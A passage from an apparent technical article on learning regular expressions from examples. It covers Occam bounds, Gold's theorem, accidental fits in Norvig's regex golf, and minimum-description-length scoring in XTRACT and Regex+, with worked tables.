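With that many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pattern of at most L characters that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. If the intended rule has at most L characters, the shortest pattern that fits the examples does too, so the guarantee covers a method that minimizes character count.

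The guarantee never covers a plain list. Under full match, a list of n strings has n(m + 1) − 1 characters, so L + 1 equals n(m + 1). The bound would then require at least n(m + 1)(ln s)/ε examples, which is more than n because (m + 1) ln s is greater than ε. Adding examples doesn't help, because each one lengthens the list by m + 1 characters and so raises the required number of examples by more than one.

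For short patterns the bound is valid but requires many examples. For the 17-character date rule, with the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 850 random examples.

Counting languages instead of patterns reduces the number of examples needed, and we can do this because two patterns with the same language make the same errors. Gruber and colleagues counted the binary languages that short expressions can describe. Their figures add up to 5,199 languages for expressions of up to eight characters, the length of `10(0+1)*`. For the same error rate and chance of failure, this count requires 116 examples, compared with 218 if we count every string of up to eight of their symbols. Thirteen random examples would guarantee only an error rate below about 59%, which is a weaker guarantee than the 50% error rate expected from a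 coin toss.

The argument works equally well for any set of H patterns fixed in advance, however long they are, so it doesn't assume that short patterns are more often correct. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives a version in which each hypothesis has its own guarantee, depending on how strongly the learner preferred it beforehand. That preference can be based on description length, but a designer who expects dates could instead prefer date formats most strongly and get a better guarantee for them.

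Philosophers disagree about how far such results justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that learning theory gives a qualified justification for preferring simplicity. A sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), extends the argument to methods that accept a worse fit in exchange for a simpler hypothesis. A scorer that weighs a length penalty against classification errors is one such method.

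For regex synthesis, the assumption about the distribution matters most. If all the test dates come from December 2026, a large enough sample can guarantee that `2026-12-\d\d` is nearly always right on dates from that month, but the guarantee doesn't cover January. Examples that people choose by hand are also not independent draws, so adding more of them may not bring the benefit that the formula predicts.

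Even when the assumption holds, whether a pattern is "nearly right" depends on how often each string occurs. Suppose strings such as 110, which start with 1 but not with 10 and contain a 0 later, make up 1% of the distribution. The overgeneral pattern `1.*0.*` wrongly accepts all of them, but its error rate is only 1%.

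## How a preference for short patterns rewards permissive ones

A length penalty works against a memorized list because the list grows with every new string. An overgeneral pattern can be very short and stay the same length however many strings there are. If a checker has only positive strings, and at least one of them has two or more characters, no passing pattern is shorter than `.*`, because a pattern of one character or none can't match a string longer than one character. A few other two-character patterns, such as `.+`, may tie with it, but the intended rule hardly ever will.

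Counting nodes instead of characters makes little difference. For the dates in the previous section, "any string of digits and hyphens" has 22 nodes in textbook notation, a pattern that lists two dates has 39, and the date rule has 163. With two or more dates to list, the permissive pattern is the smallest of the three.

### Gold's theorem

Gold's 1967 theorem shows that any method, with or without a length penalty, has trouble learning from positive strings alone. In Gold's setting, a learner is any procedure that reads an endless stream of positive strings and outputs a guess at the language after each one. The strings can come in any order, with repeats, as long as every string in the language appears at least once. The learner succeeds if it eventually outputs the right language and never changes its answer after that, although it doesn't have to detect when it has reached this point.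 To succeed on a class of languages, it must do this for every language in the class and every such stream.

The theorem is that no learner succeeds on a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The regular languages are such a class.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof as a way of building a stream that defeats any given learner. For the rule "starts with 10", it goes like this:

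1. Show the string 10 again and again. The language might be just {10}, so a successful learner must name {10} at some point.
2. When it does, add 101, and repeat 10 and 101 until the learner names {10, 101}.
3. Keep adding strings one at a time, in an order that eventually reaches every string that starts with 10.

If the learner never gets past some stage, the stream repeats the current strings forever, and the learner fails on the finite language they form. If it gets past every stage, the stream contains every string that starts with 10, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and so fails on the rule.

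This argument holds however the learner chooses among hypotheses. Johnson uses this point to correct writers who thought a bias such as "prefer simpler hypotheses" would avoid the problem. A length penalty is such a bias, so the theorem applies to it.

A fixed ranking also prevents a learner from ever picking some languages. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, considers a learner that ranks grammars by simplicity and always picks the first one that fits the positive strings. Only finitely many grammars rank ahead of any given infinite language, but that language has infinitely many finite subsets, so some of them must rank after it. Whenever one of those subsets fits the positive strings, the infinite language fits too and comes first, so the learner never picks the subset. In a ranking by character count, `.*` comes so early that the learner misses almost every other language.

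Horning describes two trivial answers, an "ad hoc" grammar that produces exactly the sample and a "universal" grammar that produces every string. Jerome Feldman had excluded both by definition in 1967, requiring a solution to generate infinitely many strings but not all of them. That requirement still allows overly permissive patterns such as `..+`, and it wrongly excludes correct finite answers such as the list of weekday names.

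#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about classes, so it doesn't make any single language unlearnable. For example, a learner that always outputs the weekday list succeeds on that list. The class of all finite languages is learnable by memorizing the examples and outputting exactly the strings seen so far. Some classes that include infinite languages are also learnable, such as those Bex and colleagues obtain by limiting how often each symbol can occur in a pattern.

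Gold's standard of success is also unusual. Johnson points out that it requires the learner to identify the exact language for every possible order of examples, but sets no time limit. The task is easier if a good approximation from typical examples is enough, but harder if time is limited.

Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that for any countable list of candidate languages, some procedure eventually produces only new strings from the right one. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that generation is easier because a generator can stay inside a safe infinite part of the language without finding its boundary. For "starts with 10", a generator could produce only strings that start with 1000. But as an answer to a regex problem, `1000[01]*` would miss six of the seven positive strings.

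Finally, the theorem assumes that there are no negative strings. Gold showed that the regular languages are learnable if the stream eventually includes every possible string with a correct label. The learner puts all the candidates in a fixed order and names the first one that agrees with every label so far. If the order is by length, this is a strict length penalty. The method works because only finitely many patterns come before the first correct one, and each gets some string wrong. Once those strings have appeared, the learner always names the first correct pattern.

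This result supports length penalties, but it doesn't establish how many strings are enough. With a few dozen, a search for the shortest pattern may find an accidental difference between the two sets.

### Accidental differences in regex golf

In regex golf, players try to write the shortest regular expression that matches every string in one list and none in another. Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd* included an expression meant to match the surnames of elected US presidents but not those of their losing opponents. Norvig (2014) wrote a program to beat it.

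The program collects fragments of up to four characters from the positive strings, including versions with dots in place of some letters, and discards any fragment that matches a negative string. It then repeatedly picks the remaining fragment with the highest score, which is 4 points for each positive string it newly covers minus 1 point per character. When every positive string is covered, the program joins the chosen fragments with "or" signs. Norvig's checker uses search, so a fragment can match anywhere in a string. In the rest of this section, a pattern "accepts" a string if it matches any part of it.

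For the presidents, the program returned a 53-character pattern, ten shorter than Munroe's. It joins fourteen fragments, such as `bu`, which matches "buchanan" and "bush", and `r.e$`, which matches "monroe" and "pierce". The pattern accepts all 35 winners and rejects all 34 losers. One of the winners is "grapartnt", a misprint of "grant" that Norvig and Pochmann (2014) corrected in a sequel. The program covered the misprint as easily as the real names, because the fragment `a.a` matches "apa".

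The elections since then add three new surnames, which make a small held-out test. The pattern correctly accepts "biden", but it wrongly rejects "trump" and accepts "harris". No pattern could have predicted the winners reliably, because the letters in a name don't determine who wins an election. The correct answer for the period is a list of the winners, which takes 277 characters with anchors, so the accidental pattern scores far better under the length penalty.

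Norvig's film example failed sooner. To separate *Star Wars* subtitles from *Star Trek* ones, the program found ` T|E.P|OP`, which has nine characters including the leading space. When Norvig added two forthcoming films in 2015, this pattern missed "THE FORCE AWAKENS", and the program's new pattern had ten characters. Norvig and Pochmann's version of the program had already found a different nine-character pattern for the original films, ending in `EW` instead of `OP`. Both nine-character patterns fit the original films by accident, and a length penalty can't choose between them because they are equally long.

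Norvig also reports a *competitive ratio*, the length of the anchored list of positives divided by the length of the solution. It is 5.2 for the presidents and 13.0 for the original films. In another puzzle, where every positive string contains "foo" and no negative string does, the answer `foo` scores 53.7. An accidental pattern can score higher than the correct one, as the next example shows, so a high ratio is not a reliable sign that the program has found the rule.

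### Multiples of three

Norvig's notebook ends with 21 multiples of three and 21 other numbers. Except for one seven-digit multiple, all are written with nine digits, using leading zeros where necessary. The program separates them with 44 characters:

`.17|4.2|1.4|06|55|009|37|0.2|00$|191|015|003`

Several fragments pick out individual small multiples, such as `003` for 000000003 and `015` for 000000015. Others rely on coincidences in the larger numbers, such as the 55 in 905586303. The pattern contains nothing about division, and it soon fails outside the test set, accepting 000000017 and rejecting 000000018.

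By a rough calculation, the pattern accepts about 45% of all nine-digit strings and is no more likely to accept multiples of three than other numbers. It therefore wrongly rejects 55% of the multiples and wrongly accepts 45% of the rest, an error rate of about 48%. A pattern that rejected everything would have an error rate of 33%.

#### Building the correct pattern

A number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is. An automaton can check this with three states, one for each possible remainder of the sum so far: 0, 1 or 2. It starts in state 0 and accepts if it ends there. The digits fall into three groups:

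- A = `[0369]` leaves the remainder unchanged.
- B = `[147]` adds 1.
- C = `[258]` adds 2, which has the same effect as subtracting 1.

We turn the automaton into a pattern by removing state 2 and then state 1, replacing each route through a removed state with an expression.

1. *Remove state 2.* From state 0, the automaton can pass through state 2 and return to 0 by `CA*B`, or continue to 1 by `CA*C`. From state 1, it can go through state 2 to 0 by `BA*B`, or back to 1 by `BA*C`.
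2. *Remove state 1.* The automaton reaches state 1 from 0 by `B|CA*C`, stays there for any number of rounds of `A|BA*C`, and returns to 0 by `C|BA*B`.
3. *Repeat the routes from 0 back to 0.* The routes that avoid state 1 are `A` and `CA*B`. Combining them with the route through state 1 gives

`^(A|CA*B|(B|CA*C)(A|BA*C)*(C|BA*B))*$`

The letter A stands for six characters and appears six times, which makes 36. B and C each stand for five characters and appear five times, which makes 50 together. The other 21 characters bring the total to 107. The pattern also accepts the empty string, but changing the last `*` to `+` prevents this without adding a character.

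The length penalty ranks the accidental pattern first at 44 characters, the rule second at 107, and the anchored list of the 21 multiples last at 211. Norvig's ratio gives the same order, with 4.8 for the accidental pattern and 2.0 for the rule.

The program couldn't have found the rule anyway, because the rule needs repetition to handle numbers of any length and Norvig left out repetition signs. He excluded them, along with character classes, mainly because they usually take too many characters. But allowing them wouldn't have changed the ranking, because the 44-character pattern would still be available and shorter.

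The correct rule ranks second, ahead of the list of test strings, only if it is written compactly. *Collected solutions for Regex Golf, Classic level set*, a page of records for these puzzles, includes a correct pattern from March 2013 with 229 characters, which is longer than the list and so would have scored worse. Another player posted the 107-character version less than an hour later.

#### Why 42 strings are too few

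There are 2^42, or about four trillion, ways to label 42 strings as positive or negative. The twelve different symbols in the accidental pattern can form about 3 × 10^47 sequences of 44 characters. Many of these sequences are invalid or describe the same language, but so many remain that an accidental fit is not surprising.

The Occam bound confirms this. If we count only sequences of up to 44 of those twelve symbols and allow a 5% chance of failure, 42 random examples guarantee only an error rate below 94%, which is useless. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% or less would take about 1,100 examples. The bound doesn't strictly apply here, because the test strings aren't a random sample, since six of the multiples are the numbers 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. It also wouldn't help to identify the rule, which makes no errors but gets a weaker guarantee from the same calculation because it is longer.

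### Listing only the negative strings

A solver can also copy out the negative strings and accept everything else. An earlier section showed this with a complement sign, which ordinary regex tools don't have, but many of them offer a *negative lookahead*. Written `(?!…)`, it succeeds at a given position only if the text that follows does not match the expression inside. For the six binary negatives, the pattern is

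`^(?!(|0|1|00|11|010)$)`

The empty alternative before the first `|` stands for the empty string. The pattern has 22 characters, the anchored list of positives has 34, and the anchored rule `^10[01]*$` has 9, so the penalty ranks the rule first in this case.

More generally, suppose there are k negative strings with an average of q characters. The strings and the "or" signs take up kq + k − 1 characters and the rest of the pattern takes eight, so the total is

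k(q + 1) + 7.

The anchored list of n positives with an average of m characters has n(m + 1) + 3, and a rule with R characters has R + 2 once anchored. The list of negatives is therefore the shortest of the three when both of these conditions hold:

- k(q + 1) + 4 < n(m + 1)
- k(q + 1) + 5 < R

The second condition doesn't involve n. Adding positive strings makes the memorized list longer, but it has no effect on the list of negatives.

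The conditions are easy to meet when the rule is long and the negatives are few. For multiples of three, R is 105 and q is 9, so a list of up to nine negatives is shorter than the rule. For the IPv4 rule from the previous section, R is 73. Suppose someone tests it with many valid addresses and four invalid strings: abc, 1.2.3, 256.1.1.1 and 1.2.3.4.5. With a backslash before each dot, the list of negatives has 46 characters, while the anchored rule has 75. The list accepts every other string, including "hello".

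A solver can shorten it by copying only fragments and leaving out the backslashes. The pattern `^(?!a|256|1.2.3)` has 16 characters and still rejects all four. Its unescaped dots match any character, so it would wrongly reject a few valid addresses, such as 192.3.0.1, but a test set may not contain any of them.

With all 21 negatives in Norvig's set, the complete list is no longer competitive. The table gives the lengths and approximate error rates over all nine-digit strings.

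| Pattern for multiples of three | Characters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Norvig's accidental pattern | 44 | 48% |
| Rule from the automaton | 107 | 0% |
| List of the 21 positives | 211 | 33% |
| Everything except the 21 negatives | 217 | 67% |

All four pass the test. The two lists are almost equally long, but the list of negatives makes twice as many errors, because two thirds of numbers are not multiples of three.

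Running patterns in an engine without lookaheads makes lists of negatives longer. For example, `^(?!42$)` accepts everything except the string 42 and is eight characters long, while `^(.?|[^4].|.[^2]|.{3,})$` does the same without a lookahead and is 24. But the restriction would also lengthen some correct patterns, because users sometimes want a list of exceptions. A website might allow any username except "admin" and "root", for example.

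### When the negatives are near misses

The best defence of length penalties is that poorly chosen negatives cause these failures. If every negative string differs from a positive one only in the feature that matters, there are few irrelevant differences by which a short pattern could separate the two sets.

The thirteen binary strings show how this can work. For strings of 0s and 1s, the rule can be written as the four-character pattern `10.*` if the checker requires a full match. No shorter pattern passes, so the length penalty selects the rule. Two of the negatives, 11 and 00, each differ from the positive string 10 by one character. Without 11, the three-character pattern `1.+` would pass, and it accepts every string of two or more characters that starts with 1. Without 00, `.0.*` would pass and tie with the rule in length.

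The regex golf records include both successes and failures. The table compares the shortest published pattern that passes the test strings with the shortest one that captures the general rule.

| Puzzle | Strings to accept | Shortest that passes | Shortest general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backrefs | Some three-letter sequence appears twice | 9 | 9 |
| Four | One letter appears four times, in every second place | 11 | 11 |
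| Prime | The number of x's is prime | 14 | 14 |
| Powers | The number of x's is a power of two | 17 | 17 |
| Abba | No two letters are followed by their mirror image | 14 | 17 |
| Order | The letters are in alphabetical order | 11 | 54 |
| Triples | The number is a multiple of three | 34 | 106 |

In the prime-number puzzle, the shortest answer is `^(?!(xx+)\1+$)`. The group `(xx+)` matches a block of two or more x's, and `\1` matches another copy of that block. The lookahead therefore rejects any string that divides into equal blocks of this kind, which means its length is not prime. This pattern goes beyond strict regular expressions, which can't refer back to earlier text. Every test string consists only of x's, so the positives and negatives can differ only in length, and a pattern can't separate them by incidental letters.

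In the alphabetical-order puzzle, however, one of the shortest answers is `^.{5}[^e]?$`, which accepts any five-letter word and any six-letter word that doesn't end in e. It works only because none of the negatives fits that description. Adding one five-letter word with its letters out of order, such as "table", to the negatives would have ruled it out.

Near misses don't always help, though. Norvig's multiples of three already include some: 000000006 is positive, while 000000005 and 000000008 are negative. The 34-character record for that puzzle handles them by listing the small multiples in the fragment `00($|3|6|9|12|15)`. When the rule needs more than 100 characters, a solver can memorize several near misses and still have a shorter pattern.

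Norvig's accidental pattern uses about two characters per positive string. If it kept growing at that rate, it would become longer than the rule after about fifty positive strings. A program that generates its own test strings can easily produce that many, but most people would write far fewer by hand.

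## Minimum description length: charging for the pattern and the examples together

A length penalty ignores how many strings a pattern accepts, so `.*` or a short accidental pattern can beat the rule. The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, adds a second charge that depends on this. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version: choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

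L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number it takes to describe the data D with the hypothesis's help. For regex synthesis, H is a pattern and D is the set of positive strings. The *pattern cost* L(H) is a length penalty measured in bits. The *data cost* L(D|H) is what it takes to pick out the examples among all the strings that the pattern accepts.

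Minimum description length adds the length of the pattern to the length of whatever else is needed to reconstruct the examples from it. A pattern that lists every example is long, but little has to be added to it. `.*` is very short, but it does nothing to narrow down the examples, so they still have to be spelled out. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) likewise notes that leaving out the length of the encoded data would give "a degenerate, over-general model".

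Suppose a pattern accepts m strings and d of them are the examples. There are C(m, d) ways to choose d strings from m, so identifying the examples takes log₂ C(m, d) bits. In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi use this code length for the data. The formula requires a finite m, so the table below counts only binary strings of up to four characters. The patterns use the eight signs `0 1 . * + | [ ]`, which take 3 bits each, and the rule appears in its shortest form, `10.*`. The examples are the seven positive strings from the first section, with no negatives.

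| Pattern | Pattern cost | Strings accepted | Data cost | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the seven positives | 90 | 7 | 0 | 90 |
| `10.*` (the intended rule) | 12 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| `1.*0.*` | 18 | 11 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| `..+` | 9 | 28 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| `.*` | 6 | 31 | 21.3 | 27.3 |

A length penalty would select `.*`, but description length favours the rule by a wide margin, even without negative strings. The choice of positives helps the rule here, because they are all the short strings in its language. If they were only 10 and 100, `10+` would take 10.6 bits and the rule 16.4.

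### The same score as a probability

Description length also has a Bayesian interpretation. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable things, so something with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. One of eight equally likely characters, for example, takes 3 bits. Conversely, a code for patterns defines a prior, which is the probability of each pattern before we see any examples. A pattern that takes L bits gets a prior proportional to 2^(−L). At 3 bits per character, each extra character makes a pattern eight times less probable.

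Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a pattern r after seeing the examples D:

P(r|D) ∝ P(r) × P(D|r).

The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability of getting these examples if r is the rule. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(r|D) = L(r) + L(D|r) + a constant.

The pattern with the shortest description is therefore the most probable one.

If the examples are independent random draws from the m strings that r accepts, each has probability 1/m and takes log₂ m bits to encode. Doubling the number of accepted strings adds one bit per example. With ten examples, a pattern that accepts twice as many strings must be at least ten bits shorter to be chosen.

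This calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. If a person picks strings without regard to the rule and labels them afterwards, every pattern that gets all the labels right has the same likelihood. The examples then take the same number of bits to encode under each of these patterns, so the score ranks them by length alone. Counting the bits for the examples is useful when the positive strings come from the rule's own language, as in *Reasoning Core*'s generated tasks, and roughly as when a user types in a few typical examples.

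Minimum description length and Bayesian inference rank patterns identically when the simple two-part score uses a fixed code. Grünwald still rejects the common claim that minimum description length is just a special case of Bayesian inference, because more refined versions use codes that have no counterpart in Bayesian textbooks, and the codes don't have to express anyone's beliefs.

### XTRACT's example

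In *XTRACT*, Garofalakis, Gionis and colleagues (2000) applied the principle to XML, a format for documents made of nested elements. An article, for instance, might contain a title followed by any number of authors. A *document type descriptor*, or DTD, uses a regular expression to specify which sequences of elements may appear inside another. Many documents have no DTD, so XTRACT infers one from the sequences they contain, which are all positive examples.

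Garofalakis and colleagues write each element name as a single letter and illustrate the score with the strings ab, abab and ababab. The score adds one unit for every character in the pattern and one for every number or choice needed to specify a string.

- `(a|b)*` costs 6 to write. To specify abab, we need the number of repetitions, 4, and then four choices between a and b, which makes 5. The three strings cost 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, for a total of 21.
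- The list `ab|abab|ababab` costs 14 to write. Each string costs 1, to say which alternative it is, so the total is 17.
- The factored list `ab|ab(ab|abab)` also costs 14 to write. The string ab needs one choice and the others need two each, for a total of 19.
- `(ab)*` costs 5 to write. Each string needs only a number of repetitions, so the total is 8.

`(ab)*` wins easily. But `(ab)+` also costs 8, so the score can't determine whether the empty string belongs to the language.

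We can extend the example to n strings, from ab up to ab repeated n times, with n(n + 1) characters in total. The list contains all of these characters and n − 1 "or" signs, and specifying the strings adds n, so its total is n² + 3n − 1. For `(a|b)*`, the pattern takes 6, the repetition counts n and the choices n(n + 1), for a total of n² + 2n + 6. The total for `(ab)*` is only n + 5.

| Strings (n) | List | Any mix of a and b | `(ab)*` |
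|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 17 | 21 | 8 |
| 7 | 69 | 69 | 12 |
| 8 | 87 | 86 | 13 |

The list has the shortest total description for one string, and the rule has the shortest from two strings on. The two wrong answers, the list and `(a|b)*`, tie at seven strings, after which the list is longer. Both totals grow with the square of n because they include every character of the examples, in the pattern for the list and in the data for `(a|b)*`. The rule adds one unit per string, however long the string is.

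#### From units to bits

XTRACT itself measures description length in bits. A pattern can contain the element names and six other symbols, `| * + ? ( )`. With two element names there are eight possible symbols, so each takes 3 bits. Encoding a choice among m alternatives takes log₂ m bits, rounded up.

Repetition counts are harder to encode because they have no upper limit, and the decoder must be able to tell where each count ends. XTRACT writes a 1 for each binary digit of the count, then a 0, then the count itself in binary. The number 4, which is 100 in binary, becomes 1110100.

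For the three strings, this encoding gives 28 bits for `(ab)*`, 47 for the factored list, 48 for the plain list and 49 for `(a|b)*`. `(ab)*` is still the shortest, but the factored list is now shorter than the plain one.

Some patterns can match the same string in several ways, each with its own encoding. XTRACT doesn't search for the shortest encoding, because trying every match would take too long. *MADIL* (2025), which synthesizes programs for the ARC benchmark's grid puzzles with a two-part score, uses the shortest description of each example.

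#### Finding the cheapest combination

XTRACT can't score every possible pattern, so it generates candidates in two steps. It first generalizes individual strings, replacing a repeated block such as ababab with `(ab)*`, or a group of letters that recur near each other with a pattern such as `(a|b|c)*`. It then factors groups of candidates, for example turning ac, ad, bc and bd into `(a|b)(c|d)`. The original strings also remain candidates, so XTRACT can still choose a pattern that just lists them.

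The final step selects a set of candidates that together accept all the strings, and joins them with "or". Garofalakis and colleagues treat this as a *facility location problem*, in which a company decides which warehouses to open, given the cost of opening each one and the cost of delivering from it to each customer. The candidates are the warehouses and the strings are the customers. The opening cost is the pattern cost, and the delivery cost is the data cost, which is infinite if the candidate rejects the string.

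Given ab, abab, ac, ad, bc, bd, bbd and bbbbe, XTRACT chooses `(ab)*|(a|b)(c|d)|b*(d|e)`. The problem is NP-hard, so XTRACT uses an approximation algorithm. The published sum leaves out the "or" signs that join the chosen candidates and the bits needed to specify which candidate each string uses, so it underestimates the description length of combinations of many candidates.

Approximating the shortest description can also worsen the fit. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a model with a shorter total description can fit the data worse than one with a longer description, where a good fit means that the examples are typical of the strings the model accepts. Only the shortest description guarantees a nearly optimal fit. They show that this problem can arise when learning automata from positive examples, which is close to XTRACT's task.

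### How XTRACT performed

Garofalakis and colleagues tested XTRACT on ten artificial DTDs and six from a newspaper industry standard. For each one they generated 1,000 random sequences and removed duplicates. XTRACT recovered all ten artificial DTDs, while DDbE, an IBM tool, recovered one. Garofalakis and colleagues also credit XTRACT with five of the six real ones, but one of those five is slightly too permissive. The original was `(a(bc)+d)*` and XTRACT returned `(a(bc)*d)*`, which also accepts `ad`.

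Six of the DTDs were real, but all the data was artificial. In *Inference of Concise DTDs from XML Data*, Bex, Neven and colleagues (2006) ran XTRACT on real documents, using source code from its developers. On a protein database, it produced some very long patterns. The table counts tokens, meaning element names and operators.

| Element | Strings given to XTRACT | Tokens in the official DTD | Tokens in XTRACT's pattern |
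|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinEntry | 843 | 21 | 185 |
| accinfo | 124 | 13 | 97 |
| genetics | 219 | 24 | 329 |

XTRACT did well on some simpler elements. For ProteinEntry, it ran out of memory on the full set of 2,458 strings, and Bex and colleagues report that it could not handle more than about 1,000. A biased choice of examples is unlikely to explain differences this large, even though they were promoting a rival method.

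Bex and colleagues blame XTRACT's final step, which joins whole patterns with "or". Most real DTDs are instead sequences of small parts, many of them optional. A sequence of ten optional elements covers all 1,024 combinations, but a list of alternatives gets longer with every new combination in the examples.

It isn't clear whether the problem is the score or the search. For genetics, the tools built by Bex and colleagues found a pattern with 22 tokens. XTRACT's has 307 more, which at 5 bits each adds 1,535 bits to the pattern's encoding, or about 7 bits for each of the 219 strings. If the long pattern reduces the encoding of the strings by more than that per string, it does have the shorter total description. That could happen if some optional elements tend to appear together, because encoding each one separately uses bits on largely predictable choices. Alternatively, XTRACT may never have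 considered the short pattern. Its developers admit that the generalization step can't detect optional elements.

In a review of the original paper, Weikum (2000) praised the use of description length but was "not fully convinced that this should be the bottom line". He worried that concise, general expressions might be harder to read. The results on real documents suggest the opposite problem, since a DTD with 329 tokens is hard to read because of its length.

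### Regex+

*Regex+*, which an earlier section mentioned for its chain of optional names, applies the principle to ordinary text. It also learns from positive strings alone, usually just a few of them. Barbone and colleagues use the Bayesian form of the score:

Weight(r) = −log P(r) − log P(inputs | r).

The two terms are called simplicity and specificity, though a lower number is better for both. The logarithms are natural, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

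A pattern in Regex+ is a sequence of parts. Each part is a literal, a single character from a class such as `[a-z]`, a run of such characters such as `[a-z]+`, or an optional version of one of these. Patterns cannot include a general "or" operator or `.*`.

The prior comes from an imaginary random process that writes patterns part by part. At each step it continues with probability 0.95, and 30% of the parts it writes are literals, chosen uniformly from 95 printable characters. A particular literal therefore has probability 0.95 × 0.30 / 95 = 0.003 and a description length of −ln 0.003 = 5.81 nats. The digit class `\d` is more probable, so its description length is only 2.41 nats.

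In the data part of the description length, `\d` gives each digit probability 1/10, so each example adds ln 10, or 2.30. `[a-z]+` has 26 options for the first letter and 27 at each later step, because the string can also end. A name of n letters therefore adds ln 26 + n ln 27, or 29.6 for eight letters.

Barbone and colleagues work through three email addresses, epertsev@ucsd.edu, jrudek@ucsd.edu and mbarbone@ucsd.edu. The table compares the desired pattern with two wrong ones.

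| Pattern | Pattern cost | Data cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[a-z]+@ucsd\.edu` (desired) | 55.4 | 82.3 | 137.7 |
| `[a-z]+@[a-z]+\.[a-z]+` (overgeneral) | 20.9 | 171.0 | 191.9 |
| `(epertsev)?(jrudek)?(mbarbone)?@ucsd\.edu` | 173.5 | 6.2 | 179.7 |

The paper gives a total of 191.0 for the overgeneral pattern, but its two parts add up to 191.9. That pattern has by far the shortest encoding because it doesn't spell out "ucsd" and "edu", but every example must then encode those letters. With the chain of optional names, the examples add almost no length, since each name is either present or absent, but the pattern itself must encode every letter.

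The runner-up, `[a-z]{2,}@ucsd\.edu`, scores 140.0, which is 2.3 higher than the winner and makes it about a tenth as probable under Regex+. Three examples are little evidence of whether one-letter names are allowed.

#### Adding up the parts

Because the score is a sum over the parts of a pattern, Regex+ can find the best pattern with a shortest-path search. For each example, it builds a graph with a node at every position in the string. Each edge between two positions is labeled with a part that matches the characters between them. For the string 15, the edge across the first character could be labeled `1` or `\d`, and an edge across the whole string could be labeled `\d+`. Every path from start to end gives a pattern that accepts the string.

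Regex+ then combines the graphs. Each node in the combined graph is a pair of positions, one in each string. An ordinary edge must carry a part that matches in both strings, while an optional part may advance in only one. For 15 and 18, the lowest-penalty path is `1\d`, with a penalty of 12.82 (5.81 for the literal plus 7.01 for the digit class). The penalty is 14.02 for `\d\d` and 17.30 for `\d+`.

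The sum is an approximation. The exact probability of a string sums over all the ways the pattern can produce it. `[a-z]+[a-z]+` can split xyz after the x or after the y, but a path in the graph counts only one split and so overestimates the description length for that pattern. Barbone and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because `[a-z][a-z]+` describes the same strings without the ambiguity.

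The size of the graph is a bigger problem. Two strings of 18 characters give 19² = 361 nodes, but five give 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. *Scalable Synthesis of Regular Expressions From Only Positive Examples*, a follow-up by Barbone and Pertseva, builds only the parts of the graph that the search visits. It guides the search by computing the lowest-cost pattern for pairs of examples. Further examples can only add to the cost, so the cost for a pair is a lower bound on the cost for the full set. The change cut memory use by a factor of 90 and nearly halved the running time.

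#### Results

Barbone and colleagues first tried Regex+ on 122 regex problems from the programming site Stack Overflow. They counted a problem as solved if the correct pattern was among a tool's top five results. Regex+ solved nine (7.4%), and a competing tool, Regel-PBE, solved two when given only positive examples. The problems were not designed for this kind of synthesis, and many came with very few positive examples. When eight programmers tried 20 of them from the examples alone, only 14 of their 160 answers were correct. Regex+ also couldn't express the correct pattern for 100 of the 122 problems.

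For each of the remaining 22, Barbone and colleagues added four positive examples intended to make the answer guessable. They also tested versions of Regex+ that used only one of the two penalties.

| Method | Solved, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Regex+ | 17 (77%) |
| Regex+ with only the pattern cost | 7 (32%) |
| Regex+ with only the data cost | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot, a 2022 version | 5 (23%) |
| Regel-PBE | 3 (14%) |

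The comparison between the three versions of Regex+ is the most informative because they differ only in their score. It supports the central claim that each penalty corrects for the other's weakness. But the researchers chose problems that suited the tool and wrote the extra examples themselves, so the 77% is probably too high.

Barbone and Pertseva later collected 373 sets of examples from 20 people who had programming experience but had not built the tool. They asked them to illustrate 19 regexes to a fictional character. Regex+ found the correct pattern for about 26% of the sets. It ran out of time or memory on only 14 to 15% of the sets, so on most of them the search finished with a wrong answer.

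Some errors come from the way Regex+ scores patterns. It has no direct way to write "one to four digits", so it must write `\d\d?\d?\d?`, and each part adds to the score. For fractions with one, two, three and four digits, that pattern scores about 51 under the published weights, while `\d+` scores 36 (lower is better). Barbone and colleagues suggest adding ranges to the grammar or giving the data term more weight.

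In other cases there is too little data. From four nine-digit numbers starting with 09, Regex+ ranks `09\d+` first at 91.1 and the correct `09\d{7}` second at 92.9. Fixing the length shortens the encoding of each example by about 3 units but lengthens the encoding of the pattern by about 14, so a fifth number would put the correct pattern first.

#### The Brazilian company numbers

Barbone and colleagues open their paper with a more revealing case. They give Regex+ two CNPJs, the identification numbers of Brazilian companies: 60.701.190/0001-04 and 02.916.265/0001-60. It returns

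`\d{2}\.\d{3}\.\d{3}/0001-\d{2}`

which they call the correct pattern. But the four digits after the slash are a branch number. Head offices normally have 0001, and other branches have 0002, 0003 and so on. The pattern therefore rejects the numbers of most branches.

Regex+ keeps the 0001 because of these weights. A literal digit adds 5.81 to the description length however many examples there are, while `\d` adds 2.41 plus 2.30 per example. For one example, `\d` adds 4.71, less than the literal digit, but for two it adds 7.01, so Regex+ keeps any digit that both examples share.

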